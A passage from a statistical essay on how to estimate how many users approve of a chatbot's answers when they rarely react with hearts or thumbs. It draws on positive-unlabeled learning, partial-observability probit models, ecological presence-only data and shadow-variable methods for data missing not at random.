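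If we know the propensities, we only need to change the counting method so that each heart counts as 1/e(x) approvals and 1 − 1/e(x) disapprovals. Suppose the propensity is 0.125% for answers and 0.5% for farewells. A heart on an answer would count as 800 approvals and a heart on a farewell as 200. The same 1,000 hearts on answers and 2,000 on farewells would imply 80% approval of answers and 40% of farewells, reversing the ranking we got by assuming constant propensity.

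The accuracy of the results therefore depends on the accuracy of the propensities. If we use ê(x) when the true propensity is e(x), we estimate approval as a(x) × e(x)/ê(x), so using half the true propensity doubles the estimated approval. Bekker and colleagues note that errors in the propensity matter only for items that people actually approve of, and that underestimating it tends to do more harm than overestimating it.

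SAR doesn't supply the propensities. It allows e(x) to be any function of the recorded features, as did the proof that reactions alone can't reveal approval. So SAR alone rules out none of the explanations of the hearts.

Sometimes an organization knows the propensities because it controls them. Bekker and Davis's 2018 paper gives the example of a hospital that tests patients for a disease according to a written protocol. Chatbot users follow no protocol when deciding whether to tap a heart, so developers have to model their propensity, either by assuming it has a particular mathematical form or by assuming that only certain features affect it.

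Suppose propensity depends only on whether the person is using a phone or a computer. We can then split the log by device, treat propensity as constant within each part, and compare answers with farewells in that part. To find levels of approval, we also need, in each part, either a kind of item that everyone approves of or some other way to find c.

This doesn't help if the type of message affects the propensity, the possibility that made the hearts ambiguous. We would have to split the log into answers and farewells and find a universally liked kind of each. If those answers drew hearts 0.125% of the time and those farewells 0.5%, we could conclude that people prefer answers. But that conclusion would depend entirely on whether we had identified both kinds correctly.

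A simulation in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* illustrates how much depends on knowing which features matter. Each of 4,000 artificial patients had four features. Two determined whether the patient had a condition, and two determined how soon a doctor would diagnose it. A model's score was the chance that it ranked a random patient with the condition above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

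A model that correctly specified which two features governed diagnosis scored 0.90, as high as a model trained on the patients' true conditions. One that assumed constant propensity scored 0.83. A model that let all four features affect both quantities averaged only 0.57, and its results varied widely between runs. When diagnosis didn't depend on the features at all, so that constant propensity was correct, the unrestricted model averaged 0.24. It ranked most pairs in the wrong order because the part that estimated propensity had captured the information about who had the condition. Allowing propensity to vary can therefore give worse results than assuming it is constant, unless there is a justified limit on how it varies.

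### Testing whether propensity is constant

It would help to check that propensity is constant before relying on that assumption, and Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024) devised a test for this in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*. If the propensity is constant, the items that drew reactions are a random sample of the approved items, so the two groups should have the same mix of features.

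The log doesn't record which items people approved of, so the test has to estimate this. It takes the class prior as given and ranks the showings without reactions by their predicted reaction rate. It then adds showings from the top of that list to the ones with reactions until the group's share of all showings matches the class prior. From this supposedly approved group, it draws 300 random sets of artificial reactions and measures how much each set's mix of features differs from the group's. If the real reactions differ from the group much more than the artificial ones do, the test rejects constant propensity.

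Teisseyre and colleagues tried four measures of difference on seven real datasets, hiding some of the labels themselves so that they knew the right answer. Two of the measures kept false alarms within the intended 5% on every dataset. The better of these two, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, detected a moderate dependence on one feature in 24% to 100% of trials, depending on the dataset, and a stronger dependence in 57% to 100%. When the assumed class prior was too high, the test's false alarms often rose above 5%.

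In those trials, between 30% and 70% of the positives were labeled. A chatbot with a propensity of 0.25% gets hearts from only one approver in 400, so nearly all the approvers have to be guessed from among the users who gave no heart. Teisseyre and colleagues warn that their guarantee for this step can become weak when the class prior is large and c is small.

No test of this kind can distinguish the three explanations of the chatbot's hearts. All three have a class prior of 60% and produce the same log, so any test will reject constant propensity equally often under each, even though constant propensity is true only if people prefer farewells. Without further assumptions, a log and a class prior can refute constant propensity only if some item's reaction rate is higher than c, which would imply approval above 100%. Here the highest rate is 0.2%, which is below the c of 0.25%.

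The test would reject. It needs 1.2 million approved showings out of two million, and because farewells have the higher reaction rate, it selects all one million of them before adding 200,000 answers. The group is then 83% farewells, while only 67% of the hearts went to farewells. If the propensity is constant, the rejection is a false alarm. The test counted every farewell as approved when a fifth weren't. It also missed about four-fifths of the approved answers, because it added only a fifth of all answers and couldn't tell which ones were approved. The proof that false alarms are rare assumes that the test has identified the approved items correctly, which it can do only if approvers and disapprovers barely overlap.

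Passing the test isn't strong evidence either. Suppose both kinds of message received hearts 0.15% of the time. The test's selection of the approved group wouldn't favor either kind, so it would detect no problem. Yet 80% of people might approve of the answers and 40% of the farewells, with those who approved of the farewells twice as likely to react as those who approved of the answers.

### Splitting the reactions into groups

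Kumar and Lambert (2023), in *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*, offer a way to estimate how many silent cases are positive when propensity varies. They use "selected not at random" for any propensity that depends on features, including what Bekker and colleagues call "selected at random". Their example is diabetes, where doctors might diagnose type 1 and type 2 at different rates.

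The starting point is PULSCAR, a method for constant propensity. It trains a model to tell labeled cases from unlabeled ones and plots the distribution of the model's scores for each group. It then scales up the labeled curve until the two curves touch. The scale at that point is the largest share of the unlabeled cases that could be positive. If propensity varies, the curves touch too early, at the subtype that is rarest among the unlabeled cases relative to the labeled ones, and the estimate is too low.

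PULSNAR groups labeled cases with similar features into clusters and treats the propensity as constant within each cluster. It then estimates the share of unlabeled cases that belong to each cluster separately and adds up the shares.

Kumar and Lambert tested PULSNAR on artificial data with five subtypes. Each subtype made up a fifth of the labeled positives, but the hidden positives were split among them in the ratio 1:2:4:8:16. PULSNAR's estimates were close to the truth whether positives made up 1% or 50% of the unlabeled cases, while each of the five other methods was wrong for at least some of these shares. They also used PULSNAR and PULSCAR to estimate how many patients had a history of unrecorded self-harm. They report that a chart review confirmed PULSNAR's estimate and that PULSCAR's was too low.

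PULSNAR can't be used to test whether propensity varies, because its clustering step always produces at least two clusters. The user must already know that it varies. If propensity is constant, two clusters may contain nearly identical cases, and PULSNAR will count the same hidden positives twice. Its total, unlike PULSCAR's, is therefore not guaranteed to be an upper limit. PULSNAR can also miss hidden positives that don't resemble any labeled case, such as a kind of answer that people like but never heart.

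PULSNAR also needs features that help to distinguish positives from negatives within each subtype. It did well on Kumar and Lambert's data because that data had such features, but the chatbot's log records only the type of message. Even a perfect version of PULSNAR would sort the hearts into answers and farewells and then look for silent showings that resemble each cluster. In this log, every silent showing looks like the showings of the same type that drew a heart. PULSNAR would therefore match half of the silent showings to each cluster and estimate that everyone had approved of everything.

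## Can the mathematical form of the two probabilities separate them?

The mathematical form can separate the two probabilities in principle, but only if we have chosen it correctly. When reactions are as rare as hearts, two opposite rankings can fit the log almost equally well even with the correct form.

In the proof that reactions alone can't reveal approval, both probabilities could be any function of the recorded features. Requiring each probability to follow a particular kind of curve instead rules out most ways of splitting the reaction rate into the two, and sometimes all but one.

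### Two decisions and one outcome

After training someone on the job, a company decides whether to offer them a permanent position, and they decide whether to seek one, but an economist sees only whether they stayed. In 1980 Dale Poirier asked when an economist can tell from such data what drives each decision. *Identification in multivariate partial observability probit* (Poirier, 2014) describes the observed outcome as the product of two yes-or-no variables that nobody observes individually. With hearts, the two variables are whether a person approves and whether they are disposed to react.

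Poirier used a probit model for each decision. It takes a weighted sum of the observed features, adds a random term from a normal distribution, and gives a yes if the total is above zero. If the two random terms are independent, then

P(both yes) = Φ(b₁·x) Φ(b₂·x),

where b₁ and b₂ are the two sets of weights and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. This is s(x) = a(x)e(x) with a definite shape for each factor. If the random terms are correlated, the correlation is a further unknown.

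In *The Cost of Partial Observability in the Bivariate Probit Model*, Ho (1982) worked out when such data fail to determine the weights. They fail if no feature affects either decision, because the data then give only a single rate, which can't determine two probabilities. They also fail if the two decisions have identical weights, because slightly increasing one set and decreasing the other by the same amount leaves the product almost unchanged. Outside a few special cases like these, no nearby weights fit as well as the true ones.

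A variable that affects only one of the decisions makes the problem much easier. Suppose that whether the code in an answer runs affects approval, but not how readily approvers react. For answers that are otherwise alike, the propensity then cancels when we divide one reaction rate by the other:

s(working code) / s(broken code) = a(working code) / a(broken code).

A variable that affects only the propensity, such as the size of the heart button, gives a ratio of propensities instead. Both ratios require an exclusion restriction, the assumption that a variable affects one hidden quantity and not the other. They don't depend on the shape of any curve.

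Without an exclusion restriction, only the mathematical form of the two probabilities can separate them. In *Bivariate probit with partial observability and a single dependent variable*, Wiggins and Poi warn users of the statistics program Stata that Poirier's model is particularly hard to estimate when the same variables enter both equations, and that the data may not determine its parameters at all. The sample command for the model in Stata's manual includes the "difficult" option, which is meant for likelihoods that are hard to maximize.

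Ho measured the difficulty by comparing estimates from the joint outcome alone with estimates from data that show both decisions. The variances were typically tens or hundreds of times larger with the joint outcome alone. In one set-up, a single feature made one decision more likely and the other less likely. The variance of its estimated effect on the second decision was 660 times larger with only the joint outcome, so an economist would need about 660 times as many cases to get the same precision. Knowing the correlation between the random terms in advance reduced the ratio to 59.

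### Heckman's selection model

James Heckman's selection model, which economists have used since the 1970s, deals with an easier problem. We see wages only for people who work, and people who could earn more may be more likely to work. But we know who works, so we can directly estimate the probability of working. We can't do the same for the propensity to tap a heart, because the log doesn't show which silent users approved.

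Heckman's model assumes that the random influences on wages and on working are jointly normal. Average wages among workers with features x are then

b·x + kλ(g·x),

where b holds the effects of the features on wages, g holds their effects on working, and k depends on how the random influences are related. The correction term λ(t) is the normal density at t divided by Φ(t). If having young children affects whether people work but not what they could earn, λ varies among people whose other features are the same, and we can measure its effect. If the same features enter both parts, only the curvature of λ distinguishes the correction from an ordinary effect of x on wages.

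As the probability of working rises from 31% to 69%, λ falls almost linearly from 1.14 to 0.51. At 50% it is 0.80, compared with 0.83 on a straight line. The estimate depends on that small gap, which comes from the assumption of normality.

Ho's comparison includes a yes-or-no version of this problem, in which one decision is always visible and the other only when the first is a yes. In the set-up described above, the variance for the partly hidden decision was 120 times larger than with full data, but only 3 times larger if the correlation was known. So seeing who was selected helps a lot, but most of the remaining difficulty comes from inferring the correlation from the shape of the data.

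Economists call this "identification by functional form", and they disagree about when it works. *The bivariate probit model, maximum likelihood estimation, pseudo true parameters* (Li, Poskitt and Zhao, 2019) studies it in models where one yes-or-no outcome affects another, and connects it to the bounds that remain when the data don't settle the answer. For a model of the same kind, Méango and Mourifié reject an earlier argument that no exclusion restriction is necessary. They show that without an exclusion restriction, more than one answer can be consistent with the data, and prove that only one is when a restriction is available.

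### Two logistic curves

Machine-learning researchers usually use the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape much like Φ. In the double logistic model, approval and propensity are both logistic functions of the same features:

s(x) = σ(β₀ + β·x) σ(γ₀ + γ·x).

Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues proved in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (2022) that the reaction rates determine these two curves. Shajarisales, Spirtes and Zhang had proved the same result in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying The Annotation Process* (2020) for what they called the sigmoidal product model.

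We can see why by plotting the logarithm of s(x) against a single feature that raises both probabilities. The logarithm of a logistic curve rises in a straight line while the curve is near zero and levels off as the curve approaches 1. The plot therefore bends once for each curve, and we can infer where each curve rises and how steeply from the position and size of its bend.

Both proofs assume we know the reaction rate for every value of the features, from minus infinity to infinity. A real log covers a limited range, which may not include either bend. If the only feature is the type of message, we have just two reaction rates, one for answers and one for farewells, rather than a curve. The model has four parameters, so infinitely many combinations of their values fit those two rates.

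Even with perfect data, the curves come without labels, because multiplication gives the same result in either order:

σ(β₀ + β·x) σ(γ₀ + γ·x) = σ(γ₀ + γ·x) σ(β₀ + β·x).

If one curve goes from 20% to 50% and the other from 80% to 30%, either could be approval. ImplicitRM, the method Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose for training reward models on copies, has the same symmetry.

### Which curve is approval?

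Researchers add an assumption to determine which curve is which. Rejchel and colleagues assume that the curve whose coefficients have the larger sum of absolute values belongs to the true class, which here means approval. Furmańczyk and colleagues make the same assumption, citing the symmetry of the function they maximize. That symmetry explains why they need some assumption, but not why this one should be true of people.

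Shajarisales and colleagues choose the curve with the smaller coefficients because they assume that the propensity is the smoother function. They argue that an ecologist who records a species at one location is likely to record it at nearby locations too, so the chance of a record should change gradually. A constant propensity is the smoothest case.

In a test of the method, people saw pictures for a fifth of a second and pressed a key to say whether each contained an animal. A picture counted as labeled if it contained an animal and the participant said so. For the five participants who made the most errors, the method classified 90% to 94% of new pictures correctly. This was less than one percentage point better than Elkan and Noto's method, which assumes that propensity is constant. A classifier trained on the true answers scored 96%.

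The assumption is plausible for animals in pictures. Whether a picture contains an animal is a matter of fact, so the true probability can jump from near 0 to near 1 while a viewer's chance of noticing the animal changes slowly. The assumption may not hold for approval of chatbot answers. Most kinds of answer might please between half and four-fifths of users, while the propensity to react depends strongly on whether the answer contains anything worth copying or the user is saying goodbye.

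The invented figures for copying in the first section are a counterexample to the rule. Approval was 50% for the factual answer and 80% for the conversational reply, a fourfold difference in odds. The propensities were 20% and 5%, a 4.75-fold difference in odds. The propensity therefore has the steeper curve, and the rule would mislabel it as approval.

The rule is also likely to fail for hearts, because Furmańczyk and colleagues and Shajarisales and colleagues both include the intercept, β₀ or γ₀, when they compare coefficients. The intercept sets the height of a curve rather than its steepness. A propensity of 0.25% corresponds to log-odds of about −6, while approval of 60% corresponds to about 0.4. If we measure features from their averages, the propensity will usually have the larger coefficients because hearts are rare. Under the rule, we would then conclude that 0.25% of people approve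 and that 60% of those who approve react.

Anyone who knows that most satisfied users don't tap hearts could correct that mistake by hand. The labels are harder to assign for an action like copying, where both curves might lie between 20% and 80%.

Shajarisales and colleagues also offer a way to avoid the tie. They borrow a curve from perception research, in which the chance of detecting something never falls below a floor, because people sometimes guess, and may never reach 100%, because attention lapses. If the propensity has such a floor, so that some approvers react however unfavorable the circumstances, and approval has no floor, swapping the curves no longer gives a model of the same form. They prove that, under these assumptions, two or more features are enough to determine everything, including the labels, except at some exceptional parameter values.

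### The ecologists' dispute

Ecologists have long argued about how much they can infer from the shape of a curve. Museums hold "presence-only" records, which show where people found a species but seldom where they looked and found nothing. A log of hearts has the same gap. *Finite-Sample Equivalence in Statistical Models for Presence-Only Data* (Fithian and Hastie, 2013) shows a map of koala sightings clustered near roads and cities, a pattern that probably reflects where people are more than where koalas are.

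*Likelihood analysis of species occurrence probability from presence-only data* (Royle, Chandler and colleagues, 2012) argues that ecologists can still estimate the probability that a species occupies a site, provided that the records are a random sample of the places where it lives. This is the constant-propensity assumption again, so an unknown multiplier remains. The logistic form is supposed to determine that multiplier, since a logistic curve multiplied by one half is no longer logistic. The software manual, *Package {maxlike}*, warns that most presence-only datasets are not random samples and that users should expect bias.

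Trevor Hastie and William Fithian replied in 2013 with two curves, an ordinary logistic curve that rose from about 3% to 82% over the range of the data and another exactly half as high. Random samples of presences from the two have the same distribution, so any method gives the same answer for both. Wang, Samarasekara and Stone reran the example in *A machine learning method for estimating the probability of presence* (2022) and confirmed this. A method that assumes an ordinary logistic curve estimates the first correctly but puts the second at twice its true height.

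Suppose a chatbot's reaction rate levels off at 0.2% as answers get better. The logistic form then implies that nearly everyone approves of the best answers, but only because we assumed that approval approaches 100%. Approval could instead level off at 50%, with a propensity of 0.4%.

A parallel argument concerned surveys in which an observer visits each site once and may miss an animal that is there. *Dealing with detection error in site occupancy surveys* (Lele, Moreno and Bayne, 2012) proposed separating occupancy from detection with a single visit, using features that affect each. *Estimates from non-replicated population surveys rely on critical assumptions* (Knape and Korner-Nievergelt, 2015) objected to single-visit methods and showed that if detection follows a scaled logistic curve, a single visit can reveal relative changes in abundance but not absolute numbers.

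Sólymos and Lele (2015), in *Revisiting resource selection probability functions and single-visit methods*, accepted the mathematics but denied that it mattered much in practice. They stated that their method needs, loosely speaking, at least one continuous feature and at least one of the two probabilities to have a logarithm that is a curve rather than a straight line. Ordinary logistic curves meet this condition. To tell occupancy from detection, the two must also not depend on exactly the same features. Sólymos and Lele pointed out that every statistical method relies on assumptions that might be false, and complained that the critics had offered no mechanism that would produce a scaled curve.

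If 70% of users never tap a heart, whatever they think of an answer, the propensity to react can't rise above 30%. A model in which the propensity approaches 100% may then wrongly attribute the missing reactions to low approval.

The condition isn't enough to guarantee good estimates, either. Wang, Samarasekara and Stone simulated curves that Sólymos and Lele had used to illustrate it. With 5,000 presences, the method worked well when the true probability got close to 100% somewhere. When the probability peaked at around 80%, the estimates varied wildly, and for one type of curve the share of runs that failed to produce any estimate rose from 2.2% to 31.4%. Using ten times as much data improved some results substantially and others only slightly. Supplying the true peak worked much better, and supplying a peak that was wrong by 10% led to errors of only about 10%. In these simulations, having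 a rough value for the peak from outside the data usually helped more than knowing the exact form of the curve.

### When only the sums are identifiable

Fithian, Elith and colleagues (2014), in *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models*, describe a case in which the form gives no help with the level at all. They modeled sightings of eucalyptus trees in southeastern Australia as a thinned Poisson process. Trees occur at random, with an expected number per unit area of λ at each location, and people record each tree independently with probability b. The density of records is then λb. If both factors are log-linear, meaning that their logarithms are weighted sums of features, then

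log(λb) = α + β·x + γ + δ·z.

Here x contains the features that affect the trees, and z contains those that affect the people recording them. If there were twice as many trees and people recorded half as large a share of them, α would rise by log 2 and γ would fall by log 2. The records would have the same distribution, so they determine only the sum α + γ.

The same thing happens to any feature that appears in both x and z. Rugged terrain might make a species rarer and also keep people away. Even an unlimited number of records would then determine only the sum of the feature's two coefficients. The effect on recording can be very large. Fithian and colleagues estimate that people recorded about 3 in 1,000 trees near Sydney and 3 in 10 million in some inland areas.

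Suppose approval and propensity were both log-linear in the length of an answer, and hearts became 50% more common with every extra hundred words. Approval might be rising by 50% at each step while propensity stays constant, or approval might be falling while propensity rises by more than 50%. So even if we knew that both curves were log-linear, we couldn't tell whether people prefer longer answers.

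Sólymos and Lele note that log-linear curves are seldom used for detection. But Fithian and colleagues point out that a logistic curve roughly matches a log-linear one when the probability is near zero. The propensity to tap a heart is near zero, so a logistic model of it is log-linear in practice.

### Two rankings from one log

Approval is often well above zero, so its logistic curve does bend, and we might hope that the bend would separate it from a log-linear propensity. A property of the logistic function prevents this when both depend on the same features:

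σ(t) = exp(t) σ(−t).

Suppose that approval is σ(t) and the propensity is exp(u), where t and u are weighted sums of the features. Then

s(x) = σ(t) exp(u) = σ(−t) exp(u + t).

The expression on the right is also a logistic approval curve times a log-linear propensity, but its approval is one minus the original, because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). An item that 80% of people like under the first explanation is one that 20% like under the second. The two explanations predict the same reactions as long as both propensities stay below 100%.

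Here are some invented figures for chatbot answers of different lengths.

| Length in words | Approval if people prefer short answers | Propensity | Approval if people prefer long answers | Propensity | Reaction rate in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94% | 0.05% | 6% | 0.8% | 0.047% |
| 200 | 80% | 0.1% | 20% | 0.4% | 0.08% |
| 300 | 50% | 0.2% | 50% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 400 | 20% | 0.4% | 80% | 0.1% | 0.08% |
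| 500 | 6% | 0.8% | 94% | 0.05% | 0.047% |

If we replace the log-linear propensities with logistic ones, so that their odds double or halve at each step, the double logistic theorem applies and the two explanations no longer match exactly. After a million showings of each length, the 100-word answers would have about 470 hearts if people prefer short answers and about 467 if they prefer long ones. Random scatter in that count is about 22 hearts, and the gaps at the other lengths are no larger. Small changes to either pair of curves would remove nearly all of the difference. The theorem guarantees that unlimited data would eventually separate the two explanations, but no log of realistic size would be enough.

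The tie-breaking rules don't distinguish the two explanations, because approval is the steeper curve in both. The class prior doesn't either, because average approval is 50% under both explanations if the chatbot shows each length equally often. A survey about only the 100-word answers would distinguish them, since approval of those answers is 94% under one explanation and 6% under the other.

A feature known to affect approval but not the propensity would also show which explanation is right. Reversing approval moves t into the propensity, so the wrong explanation would make the propensity depend on that feature. A feature that affects only the propensity wouldn't help while reactions stay rare, because we could add it to u in both explanations and they would still match.

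## Does it help that people can also report disapproval?

With a thumbs-down button, we can recover the level of approval if we find a variable that affects whether people approve but not how readily they respond. If people can only give hearts, the same variable gives us only the ratio between approval levels. Without such a variable, thumbs still mix approval with readiness to respond, though they distort the ranking less than hearts do.

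Thumbs up and thumbs down are answers to the question "did you like this?", and silence is a missing answer, so we can borrow from statistical work on missing data. Assume that people answer truthfully, so only approvers tap thumbs up and only disapprovers tap thumbs down. Let e₁ be the probability that an approver responds, which is the propensity to react, and e₀ the probability that a disapprover responds.

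### Three ways for answers to go missing

Statisticians sort missing data into three classes, building on a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin.

*Bernoulli amputation* (2024) defines answers as missing completely at random if the chance of a blank is the same whatever the data are. This would be true if a chatbot picked one conversation in a hundred at random and made those users choose thumbs up or thumbs down before they could continue. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) points out that Rubin's paper didn't use the term "missing completely at random".

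Answers are missing at random if the chance that an answer is missing depends only on things we observe. *On the definition of informative vs. ignorable nuisance process* (2019) quotes Rubin's definition, which requires the pattern of missing answers to be equally probable whatever those answers were. Suppose people who ask for code respond more often than people who chat, but within each group satisfied and dissatisfied users respond equally often. If the log records which group each user is in, the answers are missing at random.

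Answers are missing not at random if satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at different rates even within such groups. For example, a programmer may tap thumbs down when the code crashes, hoping for a better answer, but leave no rating when it works.

Hearts always belong to the third class, but a thumbs-down button makes the other two possible. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) describes Rubin's "missing at random" as the weakest simple condition under which we can ignore why answers are missing and still draw correct conclusions. It also notes that the condition can't be tested without the answers that people didn't give.

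### Weighting the replies

If answers are missing at random, we can correct for the missing ones by inverse propensity weighting, which counts each answer we have as 1 divided by the probability of getting it.

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 coding conversations and 1,000 casual ones. In the coding conversations, 60% of users approve and 10% respond. In the casual ones, 90% approve and 2% respond. True approval is 75%, but the log holds 78 thumbs up and 42 thumbs down, or 65% up. To correct this, we count each coding response as 10 conversations and each casual response as 50. The 60 thumbs up from coding then stand for 600 conversations and the 18 from casual use for 900, which makes 1,500 out of 2,000, or 75%.

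If answers are missing completely at random, every reply gets the same weight and the raw share of thumbs up is already right.

The correct weight is always 1 divided by the probability that a person with those features *and that opinion* responds. In the first two classes, opinion doesn't affect this probability, so we can estimate it from the fraction of similar users who responded. We can't do that in the third class, where opinion does affect it. Suppose 80% of coders approve, and approvers respond 5% of the time and disapprovers 10%. A thousand showings then produce 40 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down. The overall response rate is 6%, and weighting every response by 1/0.06 leaves the share of thumbs up at 67% instead of 80%. The correct weights are 20 for a thumbs up and 10 for a thumbs down, but we can't work them out from the overall response rate.

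*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) measured this failure in a simulation. The simulation used about 10,000 chatbot answers in 18 topics and counted an answer as satisfactory if the language model GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10. True approval by this definition was 62.5%. When response rates varied only by topic, the topic-weighted share of thumbs up was off by 0.2 percentage points. When dissatisfied users were also up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, the raw share was off by 36 points and the weighted share by 25.

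As they explain, the log gives two numbers for each topic (how many people responded and how many of those were positive), but there are three unknowns: approval, e₁ and e₀. They therefore add rough priors that e₁ is around 7% and e₀ is around 2.5 times as high. With these priors, they estimated approval at 54.8%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. In 50 repetitions, the interval always contained the true value.

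I doubt this would work as well outside the simulation. Morandi and Viswanathan think operators can read both figures off their feedback data, but the data give the share of all users who tap thumbs up, a(x)e₁, not the share of satisfied users who do. The ratio of thumbs down to thumbs up depends on approval as well as on e₀/e₁. In the simulation, the first belief was right on average because satisfied users' response rates were drawn from a range centered on 7%, but a real operator has no guarantee of being right on average.

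### What raw thumbs get right

Dividing the rate of thumbs up by the rate of thumbs down gives

up/down = [a/(1 − a)] × (e₁/e₀).

The first factor is the odds of approval. Readiness to respond enters only through the second, so anything that raises e₁ and e₀ in the same proportion cancels out. If people are twice as likely to react to a farewell as to an answer, whether or not they approve of it, the number of hearts will overstate approval of farewells relative to answers, but the share of thumbs up won't.

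So the share of thumbs up ranks items correctly if e₁/e₀ is the same for all of them, while ranking by hearts requires e₁ itself to be the same. The condition on e₁/e₀ isn't strictly weaker, since e₀ could vary while e₁ stays constant, but it isn't violated by hidden buttons, hurried users or anything else that reduces both kinds of response by the same factor.

Letting people report disapproval may still not separate approval from the propensity to react. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of chatbots in public use, reports that the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied significantly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. The ratio would vary if people were happier with one use than the other, but it would also vary if they were equally happy with both and complained more readily about a bad picture than about a bad role-play.

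### Finding the level with a shadow variable

In a study of children's mental health in Connecticut, researchers wanted to know how many students their teachers considered troubled, but some teachers didn't report, and their silence may have depended on what they would have said. The researchers did have a separate report from the parents of every child. Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng (2015), in *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random*, use this as an example of a shadow variable, which has to meet two conditions:

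- It is related to the answer that may be missing. Parents and teachers probably tend to agree about a child.
- Once we know the answer, it tells us nothing more about whether the person responded. A teacher who thinks a child is troubled is presumably no more likely to say so because the parents think so too.

The second condition is an exclusion restriction. (An instrument is the reverse case, a variable that affects responding but not the answer.)

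For a chatbot, let the shadow variable z be whether the code in an answer runs, which the company can check even when the user does not react. Suppose e₁ is 5% and e₀ is 10%, whether or not the code runs.

| | Approval | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Share of thumbs that are up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code runs | 80% | 4% | 2% | 67% |
| Code fails | 50% | 2.5% | 5% | 33% |

The company sees everything except the approval column. Thumbs up are 1.6 times as common when the code runs. Since e₁ is the same in both rows, approval must be 1.6 times as high. Thumbs down are 0.4 times as common, so disapproval must be 0.4 times as high. The only pair of approval rates that satisfies both is 80% when the code runs and 50% when it does not.

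In general, up(z) = a(z)e₁ and down(z) = (1 − a(z))e₀. If we divide each by its propensity and add them, approval drops out:

up(z)/e₁ + down(z)/e₀ = 1.

There is one such equation for each value of z. Here they are

0.04/e₁ + 0.02/e₀ = 1
0.025/e₁ + 0.05/e₀ = 1

These equations are linear in 1/e₁ and 1/e₀, and the solution is 1/e₁ = 20 and 1/e₀ = 10. Approval is then 0.04 × 20 = 80% when the code runs and 0.025 × 20 = 50% when it doesn't.

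This is a big improvement on the methods for hearts because we didn't need the class prior, a kind of answer that everyone likes, or a formula for how approval depends on anything. For a yes-or-no answer, any two-valued variable that meets both conditions is enough, according to Miao and colleagues, who credit this general result to a 2003 paper by Ma, Geng and Hu. Similar algebra applies to eBay sales, where the buyer and seller can report on each other.

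The method fails if approval doesn't vary with z, because the two equations are then identical and many pairs of e₁ and e₀ satisfy them. It also fails with hearts alone, which give only the first ratio, so approval rates of 80% and 50% would fit the data as well as 16% and 10%.

The data can sometimes show that a shadow variable is invalid. If e₁ and e₀ don't depend on z, any change in z that raises the rate of thumbs up must lower the rate of thumbs down, so a variable that raises both is invalid. A variable is also invalid if its equations give a propensity below zero or above 100%. With three or more values of z, there are more equations than unknowns, and they may contradict each other, which also rules the variable out. But a variable can pass all these checks and still be invalid.

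### Star ratings need a richer shadow variable

If users give one to five stars, there are five propensities to find. Let r(y, z) be the share of showings that draw a rating of y stars, and q(y) the probability that someone who would give y stars actually does. The equation for each z becomes

r(1, z)/q(1) + r(2, z)/q(2) + … + r(5, z)/q(5) = 1.

Solving for five unknowns takes at least five equations, so knowing whether the code runs is no longer enough. Miao and colleagues note that a shadow variable with two values already fails when the answer has three levels.

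Even five values of z aren't enough if some of the equations follow from the others. The general requirement, called completeness, is that the only function h(y) of the rating that averages zero among responders at every value of z is h = 0. If a nonzero h did too, we could add a small multiple of it to 1/q(y) and every equation would still hold, so we couldn't tell the two sets of propensities apart from the data.

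*Nonparametric inference about mean functionals of nonignorable nonresponse data* (Li, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2021) shows that the average rating can be identifiable even when the full distribution of ratings isn't. For example, suppose the chance that the code runs goes up by the same amount with each extra star. Then we can work out silent users' average rating from the share whose code ran, but not how many of them would have given three stars.

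*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) drops completeness and keeps only the exclusion restriction. It computes the highest and lowest average rating that satisfy the equations. Its shadow variables are assessments that a language model makes from a conversation's transcript. The assessments needn't be accurate or unbiased, and a useless one just doesn't narrow the range. In experiments that combined real customer-service dialogues with partly simulated data, the ranges were about 89% narrower than without the assessments.

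### Allowing for other features

The exclusion restriction is more plausible if we compare similar showings, such as answers of the same length on the same topic. With many features there are too few replies in each cell to solve the equations separately, so we need models. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2015), in *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random*, use three:

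- An outcome model describes the answers and the shadow variable among people who responded.
- A baseline response model gives the probability that people with one particular answer, say thumbs down, respond.
- An odds-ratio model describes how the odds of staying silent change with the answer.

They give three estimators of average approval. The first is

average of [W × R × (Y − M) + M].

R is 1 for people who responded and 0 for everyone else, and Y is 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down. M is the predicted approval among silent people with the same features, and W is 1 divided by the probability of responding given those features and the answer. We start with M for everyone and correct it using the errors we see among responders, weighted by W to represent the whole population.

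The second estimator reweights the replies and the third adjusts the outcome model. The second always gives an approval rate between 0% and 100%, but the first may not when some weights are very large.

All three are "doubly robust", meaning that they converge to the truth if the odds-ratio model and at least one of the other two models are right. The odds-ratio model has to be right because it alone describes how silent people differ from responders. Ordinary doubly robust methods set that difference to zero, which means assuming that answers are missing at random.

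The method in *A Versatile Estimation Procedure without Estimating the Nonignorable Missingness Mechanism* (Zhao and Ma, 2019) works even if its assumed model of who responds is wrong, but it needs a correct model of how the answer depends on the features. All of these methods still need a valid shadow variable.

### The price of a weak shadow variable

In theory, any difference in approval between the two values of z is enough. In practice a small difference is nearly useless. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, measures relevance from 0 to 1 by how closely the shadow variable tracks the part of the outcome that other features leave unexplained. With n observations, the standard error is proportional to

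1/(relevance × √n),

so a variable half as relevant needs four times as much data. For a yes-or-no outcome, relevance has to exceed roughly 1/√n. Below that, an honest confidence interval for how responding depends on the outcome is unbounded, which correctly shows that the data are uninformative.

Rare reactions make this worse. I calculated approximate standard errors for the thumbs example, with each kind of answer shown 10,000 times and average approval held at 65%.

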